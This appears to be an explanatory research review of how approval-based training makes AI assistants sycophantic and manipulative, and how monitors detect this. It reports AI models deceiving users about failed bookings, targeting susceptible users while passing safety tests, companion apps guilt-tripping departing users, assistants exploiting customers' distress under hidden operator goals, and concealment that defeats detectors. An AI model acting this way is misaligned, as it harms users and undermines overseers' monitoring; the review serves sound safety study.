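Developers shape an assistant by scoring its replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the scores reflect several things, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. One common source of scores is a preference model, a second program that learns from people's choices between replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Another is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

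A man who has lent his savings to a cousin might ask an assistant whether he did the right thing. The assistant could praise his loyalty or ask whether they agreed on a repayment date. If 80 in 100 such users approve of the praise and 70 in 100 approve of the question, training on user approval makes praise slightly more likely. The next version praises people more often and earns more approval for it, and the cycle repeats. The assistant learns to do this even though the developer only wanted satisfied users and the users gave their honest opinion.

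Dependence can grow the same way. People give feedback within minutes, but the harm from relying on an assistant may take months to appear. If the developer also rewards return visits or time spent, a user who can't manage without the assistant counts as a success.

Training on users' ratings can favour different behaviour with different people, because users reveal a lot about themselves in their messages. Training on paid reviewers' ratings mostly avoids this risk. The model usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will score it, so training can only favour what pleases reviewers on average.

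### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this mechanism in simulation. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and rate its replies, then trained it on the ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft when users wanted support for them. In another task, where its booking software failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

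Realistically, not every user would reward such replies, so the researchers also ran versions of the personal-advice task in which only a minority did. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information for the minority hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to pick out, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

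Attempts to prevent the problem sometimes made it harder to see. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harmful advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on those tests than the original model.

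This kind of targeting is closer to a hidden objective than to a habit, because the model adapted its behaviour to whatever earned each user's approval. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, the reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for those people's own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The researchers also designed these tasks to reward bad advice, and their models, the largest of which was Gemma-2 27B, are small and now more than two years old. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often commercial assistants behave this way.

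### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder form of the problem reached the public about six months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

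The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company made this diagnosis itself within a week, and training may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery.

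OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem partly because none of the tests that could affect the release decision measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it missed the same problem that the training did. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

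OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. In October 2025, it published results from a new test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that, ten days before the update, the company had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks covered by its pre-release framework. Keeping it might not have helped, because a test for large-scale manipulation could easily miss a model that agrees too readily with individual users.

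A model that flatters nearly everyone, including people who find it irritating, may just have a tendency to flatter, not a different goal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further than the evidence when he told Fortune that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured related behaviour in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations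 as none, mild, moderate or severe, so no person had to read private conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | About 0.5% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | About 0.5% |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | About 0.9% |

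The last column is an estimate that divides the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer analysis by 1.5 million, assuming they all came from the main sample. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. At the study's rate of severe belief distortion, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

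More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The initial screening also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations.

These rates measure the potential for harm, not manipulation, and could include someone who asked Claude to write a break-up message and sent it unchanged. Where users' beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement, and Claude rarely made things up. Users generally asked for the agreement and then built on it. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly told people they were right about being followed or spied on, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. This was dangerous, but it looks like a habit because Claude had no apparent stake in the outcome.

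Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never go back and say so.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Ratings were above average even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted against their own values. Thumbs-down ratings therefore seem to work as a warning mainly after people realise something has gone wrong.

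A developer who trained directly on these ratings would risk rewarding the problem. Anthropic's preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did better but didn't correct the problem. The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the full set.

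The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the change was in the models, the users, or just the kind of user who leaves ratings.

### Warmth makes models less accurate

Sycophancy can also appear when nobody rewards a model for winning approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with language models and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

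The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on plain questions were all below 9.

Further tests suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, broad knowledge. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and the models may have learned from human text to associate a warm tone with a reluctance to contradict.

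A friendly system prompt can have a similar effect. The 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that instructing two models to be warm raised their error rates when the user stated a false belief, by up to 12 points in one and 14 in the other, though less consistently than training did. An operator who asks only for a kinder tone could get an assistant that is less likely to correct people. Users may not notice, since Yazan and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers more often from a warm chatbot.

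*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes the broader hypothesis that making assistants useful may also give them qualities that get past the checks people normally apply to what others tell them. If so, an assistant could weaken people's judgement without saying anything false or having any goal of its own.

### Guilt and curiosity at the end of a chat

Behaviour that benefits the operator is easier to see in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

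In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

These figures are shares of goodbyes, and most conversations end without one. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots and Flourish, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, though the proportion was much higher in long conversations.

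To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones modelled on the apps. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
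|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, but not because people were enjoying it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

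People rated the most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were not detectably more inclined to quit the app or complain about it. The clingy and forceful replies provoked much more resentment, and some participants went on Reddit to compare the chatbot to a possessive ex. An operator that dropped whatever users complained about would therefore probably keep the promise of one more thing. Complaints would not have exposed the empathetic chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' privacy trial either.

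The hook also worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it seems to depend little on rapport. Part of its effect is almost automatic, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply.

The audit of the apps can't show where the manipulative replies came from. An operator might have asked for them, or training on engagement might have encouraged them. Some of the possessive replies may also reflect how a character was written, since the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create many of Character.ai's characters.

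### Who benefits from the trust

The five apps with manipulative replies all sold premium features, and Flourish did not, which fits a commercial explanation. Advertising fits less well, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies among the five and Chai had the lowest. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from the effects of their other differences.

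Erickson (2026) argues in *The Fake Friend Dilemma* that the problem goes beyond companion apps. The dilemma arises when people trust an assistant that seems supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Erickson's categories of resulting harm include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. On this view, users' trust gives whoever controls the assistant power over them. This is an argument about incentives and does not establish how often companies act on them.

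The simplest case is undisclosed sponsorship, which an operator can write into the system prompt, as the researchers did in the e-book experiment described earlier. The same bias could arise without an instruction. Suppose a shop tests 20 versions of its assistant and keeps the one that sells the most. If that version happens to leave out cheaper alternatives, the shop has selected for the omission without asking for it or knowing about it. Comparing the assistant's recommendations with the products available would be a better check than reading its system prompt.

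### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now publish some test results on this behaviour in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" replies. An assistant can overcorrect for flattery by becoming discouraging, which would not help Ruth or Daniel either.

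Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" version of another Claude model, Mythos 5.1, could run an online influence campaign. This version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The test measures what the model can do when asked, so the score is evidence of capability, not of a habit or a hidden objective. Anthropic adds that the test measures performance in simulation and appears saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

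OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The card also has a section on models that reason, in their written thinking, about how they will be graded. A model that can tell when it is being tested might flatter people less in tests than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues' model did not need this awareness to pass the sycophancy tests, because the tests contained nothing to trigger its behaviour towards susceptible users.

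### Is there any sign of a plan?

Some of the Claude conversations got worse in a way that resembles a confidence game. Most conversations that put the user's beliefs at risk escalated, and the user's claims grew more elaborate as the assistant kept agreeing. But users mostly drove this escalation, and an assistant that agrees with each new message will produce the same pattern without planning ahead. Conversations in which people handed value judgements or actions over to the assistant were more often stable.

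Companion apps are also poor evidence of planning, because their guilt trips came after only four exchanges of small talk and needed no preparation. The models in CogManip used tactics in an order that looks like stages, but they had been told to pursue a hidden goal.

Williams and colleagues looked for longer-term manipulation more directly by rewarding their model over conversations of up to ten turns. It behaved no worse than when they trained it on one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective with better methods, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

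A more convincing test would start many identical conversations with an assistant that has not been told to manipulate, and vary only what it could gain later. If the assistant was warmer or discouraged second opinions in its early messages only when it had something to gain, that would be hard to explain as a habit.

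## Can automatic monitors recognise it from the text?

Automatic monitors recognise some friendly, trust-building manipulation. General-purpose safety filters miss almost all of it, while programs trained on examples of manipulation catch a good deal more. Even the trained programs do less well when an assistant comforts and pressures someone in the same sentence, and the text alone often can't show whether the pressure came from an operator's hidden objective.

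### Filters that read one message at a time

Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to screen chat messages: Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard 3. They could not ethically send victims' real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The scammer flattered the victim, invented past hardships, hinted at wealth and talked about a shared future, but the dialogues ended before the stage when scammers take the money. Three experts on these scams read 40% of the dialogues to check their accuracy.

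For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scams, ordinary chats and overpayment scams, in which the criminal pretends to have paid too much and demands the difference. There were 250 dialogues of each type. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
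| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam, trust-building only | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues count none of the flagged romance scams as correct detections, because every flag gave the wrong reason. OpenAI's tool, for example, classed an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. This standard is stricter than recall, which would count all 47 dialogues the tool flagged as correct because they were scams. But a reviewer who opened one and found a harmless joke would probably have dismissed the alert. Each dialogue also had at least 210 turns, which gave the tool many chances to make a mistake.

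The filters failed partly because they check for other kinds of content. OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly detect abusive or harmful language, so they missed even the threatening tax scams. Llama Guard covers non-violent crime and privacy, so it can flag a demand for unpaid tax but not a good-morning message.

Adding a category for romance scams would not solve the problem, because a scammer and a friend can ask how someone slept in the same words. A filter that flagged the question would also flag friendly conversations. The signs of a scam appear across a sequence of messages, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast, followed by talk of investments. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect that pattern. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) groups messages from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations because the same message can be harmless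 or part of grooming, depending on the messages around it.

The test doesn't show whether the filters would have caught the request for money. But by then the victim would already trust the scammer, and in the compounds a senior colleague would usually have taken over the conversation. Gressel and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in August 2025, so the companies have had time to improve their tools, and the figures may not apply to current versions.

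Some newer filters read several turns together. *HRGuard* (2026) tests one for users who want an assistant's help in manipulating somebody else. Without the filter, the small model Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful help in 77.2% of direct attempts. One version of the filter cut this to zero, or to 8.8% when users reworded their requests to disguise them, and another version kept it at zero in both cases. But these users reveal what they want; one, for example, asks for a schedule of messages that will keep them on someone's mind while sounding caring instead of controlling. An assistant with a hidden objective has no reason to reveal it, so these results are little evidence of whether a filter could catch the assistant in Ruth's budgeting app.

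### Detectors that look for manipulation

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs could recognise manipulation by chatbots specifically. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B wrote both sides of conversations in which a chatbot steered a user towards a particular choice. Each prompt combined a scenario, such as a family going through airport security, with a target, such as selling them a paid fast pass. It also told the chatbot to use one of seven manipulative tactics, to be persuasive, or to be helpful.

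Seven paid annotators then rated 553 of the conversations. They saw manipulation in 84% of those whose prompt had asked for it, 75% of those whose prompt had asked only for persuasion, and 10% of the helpful ones. As in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the prompt did not have to name a tactic to produce manipulation.

The table shows how well the annotators agreed and how two detectors performed. The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked only from definitions of the tactics. Contro and colleagues trained the smaller program, BERT+BiLSTM, on part of the annotated data and tested it on the rest.

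| | Annotators' agreement | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | BERT+BiLSTM precision | BERT+BiLSTM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Heightening fear | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Making users doubt their judgement | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
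| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Making users feel inadequate | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's F1 score for detecting manipulation in general was 0.91, and the smaller program's was 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. Most of the data was manipulative, which makes high F1 scores easier to get. Contro and colleagues report that 80% of the conversations had a manipulative prompt, but their table of annotations implies about 60%. Judging by what the annotators saw in each group, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the conversations were probably labelled "manipulative".

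A program that flagged every conversation would then have an F1 score of roughly 0.80 to 0.86, about the same as the smaller detector. Gemini scored higher, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 30% to 45% of the harmless conversations, far too many for an app where manipulation is rare. Contro and colleagues conclude that neither detector is ready for real-world use.

Of the seven tactics, reciprocity pressure is the closest to rapport-based manipulation. The chatbot does the user a small favour before making its request, as in Regan's Coke experiment. Gemini found 44% of these cases and the smaller program found 21%, each detector's lowest recall in the table. The favour by itself is ordinary help, and the annotators saw fewer other tactics in these conversations, so the detectors had less evidence to use.

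Contro and colleagues took their tactics from Noggle's encyclopedia entry but left out charm, the first method it describes. No tactic on their list covers flattery or insincere sympathy, so the dataset can't show how well a detector would recognise an assistant that manipulated someone entirely through charm.

### Counting cues in conversations with real people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a 100-point scale, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read cards that favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version it was also told to use specific manipulative cues, and in the other it was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

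A second language model then searched the policy conversations for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version given only a goal. But the two versions often had similar effects on people. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows what share of the participants who began on the opposite side changed sides.

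| Changed sides | Cards | Goal only | Goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | about 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In health, the model clearly changed more minds when it was instructed to manipulate than when it was given only a goal. In policy and investment, the two versions did not differ significantly. On policy, the version instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often but had about the same influence. A monitor that counted cues would rate the version given only a goal as far safer.

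Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may use them when someone is already resisting.

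None of the eight cues covers rapport-building, although the wider taxonomy they come from, by El-Sayed and colleagues, does. The researchers chose the eight after consulting outside experts, who considered them the most important for tracking threats to people's ability to reason for themselves. The cue closest to rapport-based manipulation is casting doubt on other sources, which would probably cover the remark to Ruth that her sister had not seen the figures.

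The automated judge was also much better at clear cases than at borderline ones. It correctly classified 94.8% of the examples that experts had marked as clearly positive or negative. On a harder set of replies, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge slightly more than chance (alpha 0.15) and with lay raters no more than chance. If people disagree this much about borderline replies, nobody can measure a monitor's accuracy on them with much confidence.

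### Predicting how far a belief will move

A monitor could also try to predict the effect on the user instead of detecting tactics. Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches using their participants' conversations with a GPT-4o assistant. They had GPT-4o assess every conversation using prompts from four earlier research projects on persuasion and manipulation, then compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved on a 100-point scale. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the shift, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Correlations for the other measures, including tests for deception and manipulative tactics, were all between -0.05 and 0.04.

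The researchers then gave each transcript and the person's starting belief to four language models, and asked them to predict the person's belief afterwards. When the models had no personal details, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores noticeably improved only DeepSeek's predictions. Part of the correlation may come from the starting belief, since someone who begins at 95 has little room to rise.

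A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average shift for everyone. GPT-4o underestimated how much people's beliefs shifted, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B overestimated it, even though the paper's abstract reports that models systematically underestimate it.

A better predictor of belief shift would still not detect manipulation on its own, because good advice also changes beliefs and some of the hidden incentives in the study were benign. A manipulative conversation also involves process harm even if it doesn't change the person's beliefs. Predicted belief shift could help reviewers decide which flagged conversations to read first, but they would need other evidence to tell whether the influence was manipulative.

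### Sympathy as a sales argument

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of warm, self-interested advice. It studied assistants that use something a customer has disclosed as a reason to take the option the operator wants. In its main example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When its system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

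The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 invented scenarios. In some messages the customer mentioned anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to talk to, and in matching messages the customer said the opposite. When given an open instruction to promote one option, 12 of the 15 models used distress or money trouble as a sales argument more often than they used its opposite. The models typically told anxious customers that the option would bring relief. When they exploited a customer's isolation, they most often offered to be the one the customer could rely on.

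Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell replies that exploited a disclosure from ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. General-purpose models not trained for the task were right at most 62% of the time. A small model that the researchers trained for it was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. Its accuracy was slightly above average on replies from GPT and Gemini, even though its training examples came only from open-source models.

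The same reply can be exploitative or harmless depending on what the customer has said. On the 4,226 replies that changed category when the researchers reversed the customer's disclosure, a detector given only the reply did no better than chance, while one also given the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time.

The detector made more mistakes with the people who most needed protection. Among replies from the open-source models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies when the customer had disclosed a difficulty, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a comforting sentence and an exploitative one share most of their words. For instance, both versions of Daniel's sleep assistant opened with the same sympathetic sentence.

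Telling whether the operator was responsible is harder still. Models sometimes push an option unprompted, so the researchers trained another detector to separate those cases from replies written under a hidden goal. They measured how often it ranked a goal-driven reply above one without a goal; guessing would give 50%. When the system prompt stated the goal openly, the detector scored about 94%. When the prompt also told the assistant to hide the goal and sound neutral, the score fell to 61% for open-source models and 53% for the others. Two people who judged a sample of these covert cases were right 56% and 66% of the time.

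The detector's score depended heavily on how the assistant hid the operator's goal. In this test, the same detector scored 88% when the assistant wrote like a caring friend and 48% when it gave only plain facts. Training the detector on several styles, including covert ones, raised its score for covert replies from the closed models to 84%, but a new style of concealment could lower it again.

The study used only single question-and-answer exchanges, so no assistant had time to build rapport over several days before making its request. Two language models labelled the replies. They matched human annotators well on replies where the humans agreed with each other, but the models agreed with each other only moderately about what counted as exploitation (alpha 0.60).

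### Evidence beyond the wording

If the wording is ambiguous, an investigator can compare the assistant's advice with and without the operator's incentive. Jiang and colleagues used this comparison to produce their data. They asked each model the same question 20 times without giving it a goal, kept the scenarios where at least 80% of the clear answers agreed, and then told the model to promote the other option. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies pushing that option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

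An investigator could apply the same test to Ruth's budgeting assistant by asking the underlying model about a £600 car repair with and without the instruction to sell loans. If it suggested a £3,000 loan with the instruction and paying by instalments without it, the comparison would expose the bias even if every sentence sounded reasonable. The method requires access to the same model without the operator's prompt. It also measures a tendency over many replies, so it can't show what caused any one of them. And if training has made the model itself biased, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the version without the prompt will share the bias.

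Reading the system prompt is more direct where an investigator can obtain it. The investigator would have to look for undisclosed goals as well as named tactics, since a goal alone was enough to change many people's minds in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms make operators register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could check whether an assistant had been told to promote something. They did not test this, and an operator could leave a goal off the register.

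Gressel and colleagues recommend reading the whole history, though they did not test this. The available tests involve human scammers. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026), Liu, Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 152 short Reddit excerpts into Whitty's seven stages. It recognised 43 of the 58 grooming excerpts but only 8 of the 28 first requests for money. It mistook the other 20 for later requests, because an excerpt on its own often doesn't show whether the victim has paid before. All the excerpts came from scams, so the test did not measure false alarms.

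Training still matters when a monitor can see more of the conversation. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Programs trained on these conversations were much better than language models without that training at judging whether the scammer was about to make the final demand, such as for payment. Even strong language models were only moderately good at predicting the scammer's next move. With an assistant, the relevant history may also be spread over many sessions, like Ruth's two weeks of messages, so a monitor that started afresh each day would miss part of it.

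A developer can also monitor a model's private reasoning or its internal computations. The judge in CogManip read each assistant's private reasoning as well as its replies, so Yue and colleagues' scores don't show how much a monitor would detect from the replies alone. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a language model computes while processing text, so it doesn't depend on anything the model writes. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Brandon Jaipersaud, David Krueger and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, which used probes to trace how persuasion develops over multi-turn conversations.

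Probes are of little use to outside auditors because they require access to the model's internal computations, which companies with closed models don't normally give. The 2025 work also studied persuasion, which can be honest. To use a probe as a monitor, a developer would have to show that it responds differently when an assistant recommends a loan because the loan suits Ruth than when the assistant recommends it because the operator earns a commission.

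## How early can a monitor warn, and at what cost in false alarms?

A monitor can prevent harm only if it warns before the conversation ends, and the earlier it warns, the less evidence it has. Programs tested on conversations between people have sometimes warned very early, but usually with far more false alarms than a large service could handle.

### Warn or wait

*Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) defines the task of early detection for the online grooming of children. After each new message, a program reads the conversation so far and either warns or waits. Once it warns, it can't take the warning back. It never declares a conversation safe while more messages may come, because a predator could then get past it with a long, harmless opening.

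The same rule makes sense for assistants. In the budgeting example, the manipulative assistant's second message to Ruth was identical to the honest assistant's, so a monitor that cleared the conversation on day 2 would have missed everything that followed.

### Two scores that penalise delay

Recall and precision are the same whether a warning comes on the first message or the last. Researchers looking for early signs of depression in social media posts have developed two scores that also account for delay.

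The Early Risk Detection Error, or ERDE, comes from Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. It gives each case a cost, and the overall score is the average, so lower is better. A missed case costs 1, a harmless case left alone costs 0, and a false alarm costs a fixed amount that the evaluator chooses. A correct warning after *k* messages costs:

cost(*k*) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

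Here *o* is a deadline. The penalty is close to 0 well before *o*, 0.5 at *o* and close to 1 soon after.

A monitor's score depends heavily on the penalty for a false alarm. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes a competition that set this penalty at 0.129, roughly the share of people in the test who were depressed, so one missed case counted as much as nearly eight false alarms. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, the same rule would set the penalty at 0.001, and flagging every conversation immediately would score about as well as flagging none.

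The other score, latency-weighted F1, comes from Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. It multiplies F1, which combines precision and recall, by a measure of speed:

penalty(*k*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*k* − 1)))

speed = 1 − the median penalty for correct warnings

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

A warning given right after the first message has no penalty. The penalty grows for later warnings, and *p* controls how quickly. To make the penalty reach 0.5 at message *m*, the evaluator sets *p* to ln 3 / (*m* − 1).

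Ruth's assistant suggested the loan in its fifth message. The table applies both formulas to her conversation, counting only the assistant's messages. The ERDE deadline is message 5, and *p* is 0.275 so that the penalty also reaches 0.5 at that message.

| Warning after message | Day | What has just happened | ERDE cost | Latency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Questions about money and family | 0.02 | 0 |
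| 3 | 4 | Remark about her sister | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 6 | Eligibility check | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 9 | Loan suggestion | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 12 | False deadline | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 14 | Ruth has taken the loan | 0.95 | 0.75 |

A monitor with an F1 of 0.80 would have a latency-weighted F1 of 0.59 if its correct warnings typically came after the third message, and 0.49 if they came after the fourth.

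Neither formula includes the day Ruth commits to the loan. A warning on day 12 could still keep her from taking it, and a warning on day 14 would be too late, but their scores differ by only 0.07 under either formula. For manipulation that ends in a purchase or payment, it would make more sense to count a warning as a miss if it comes after the user has acted.

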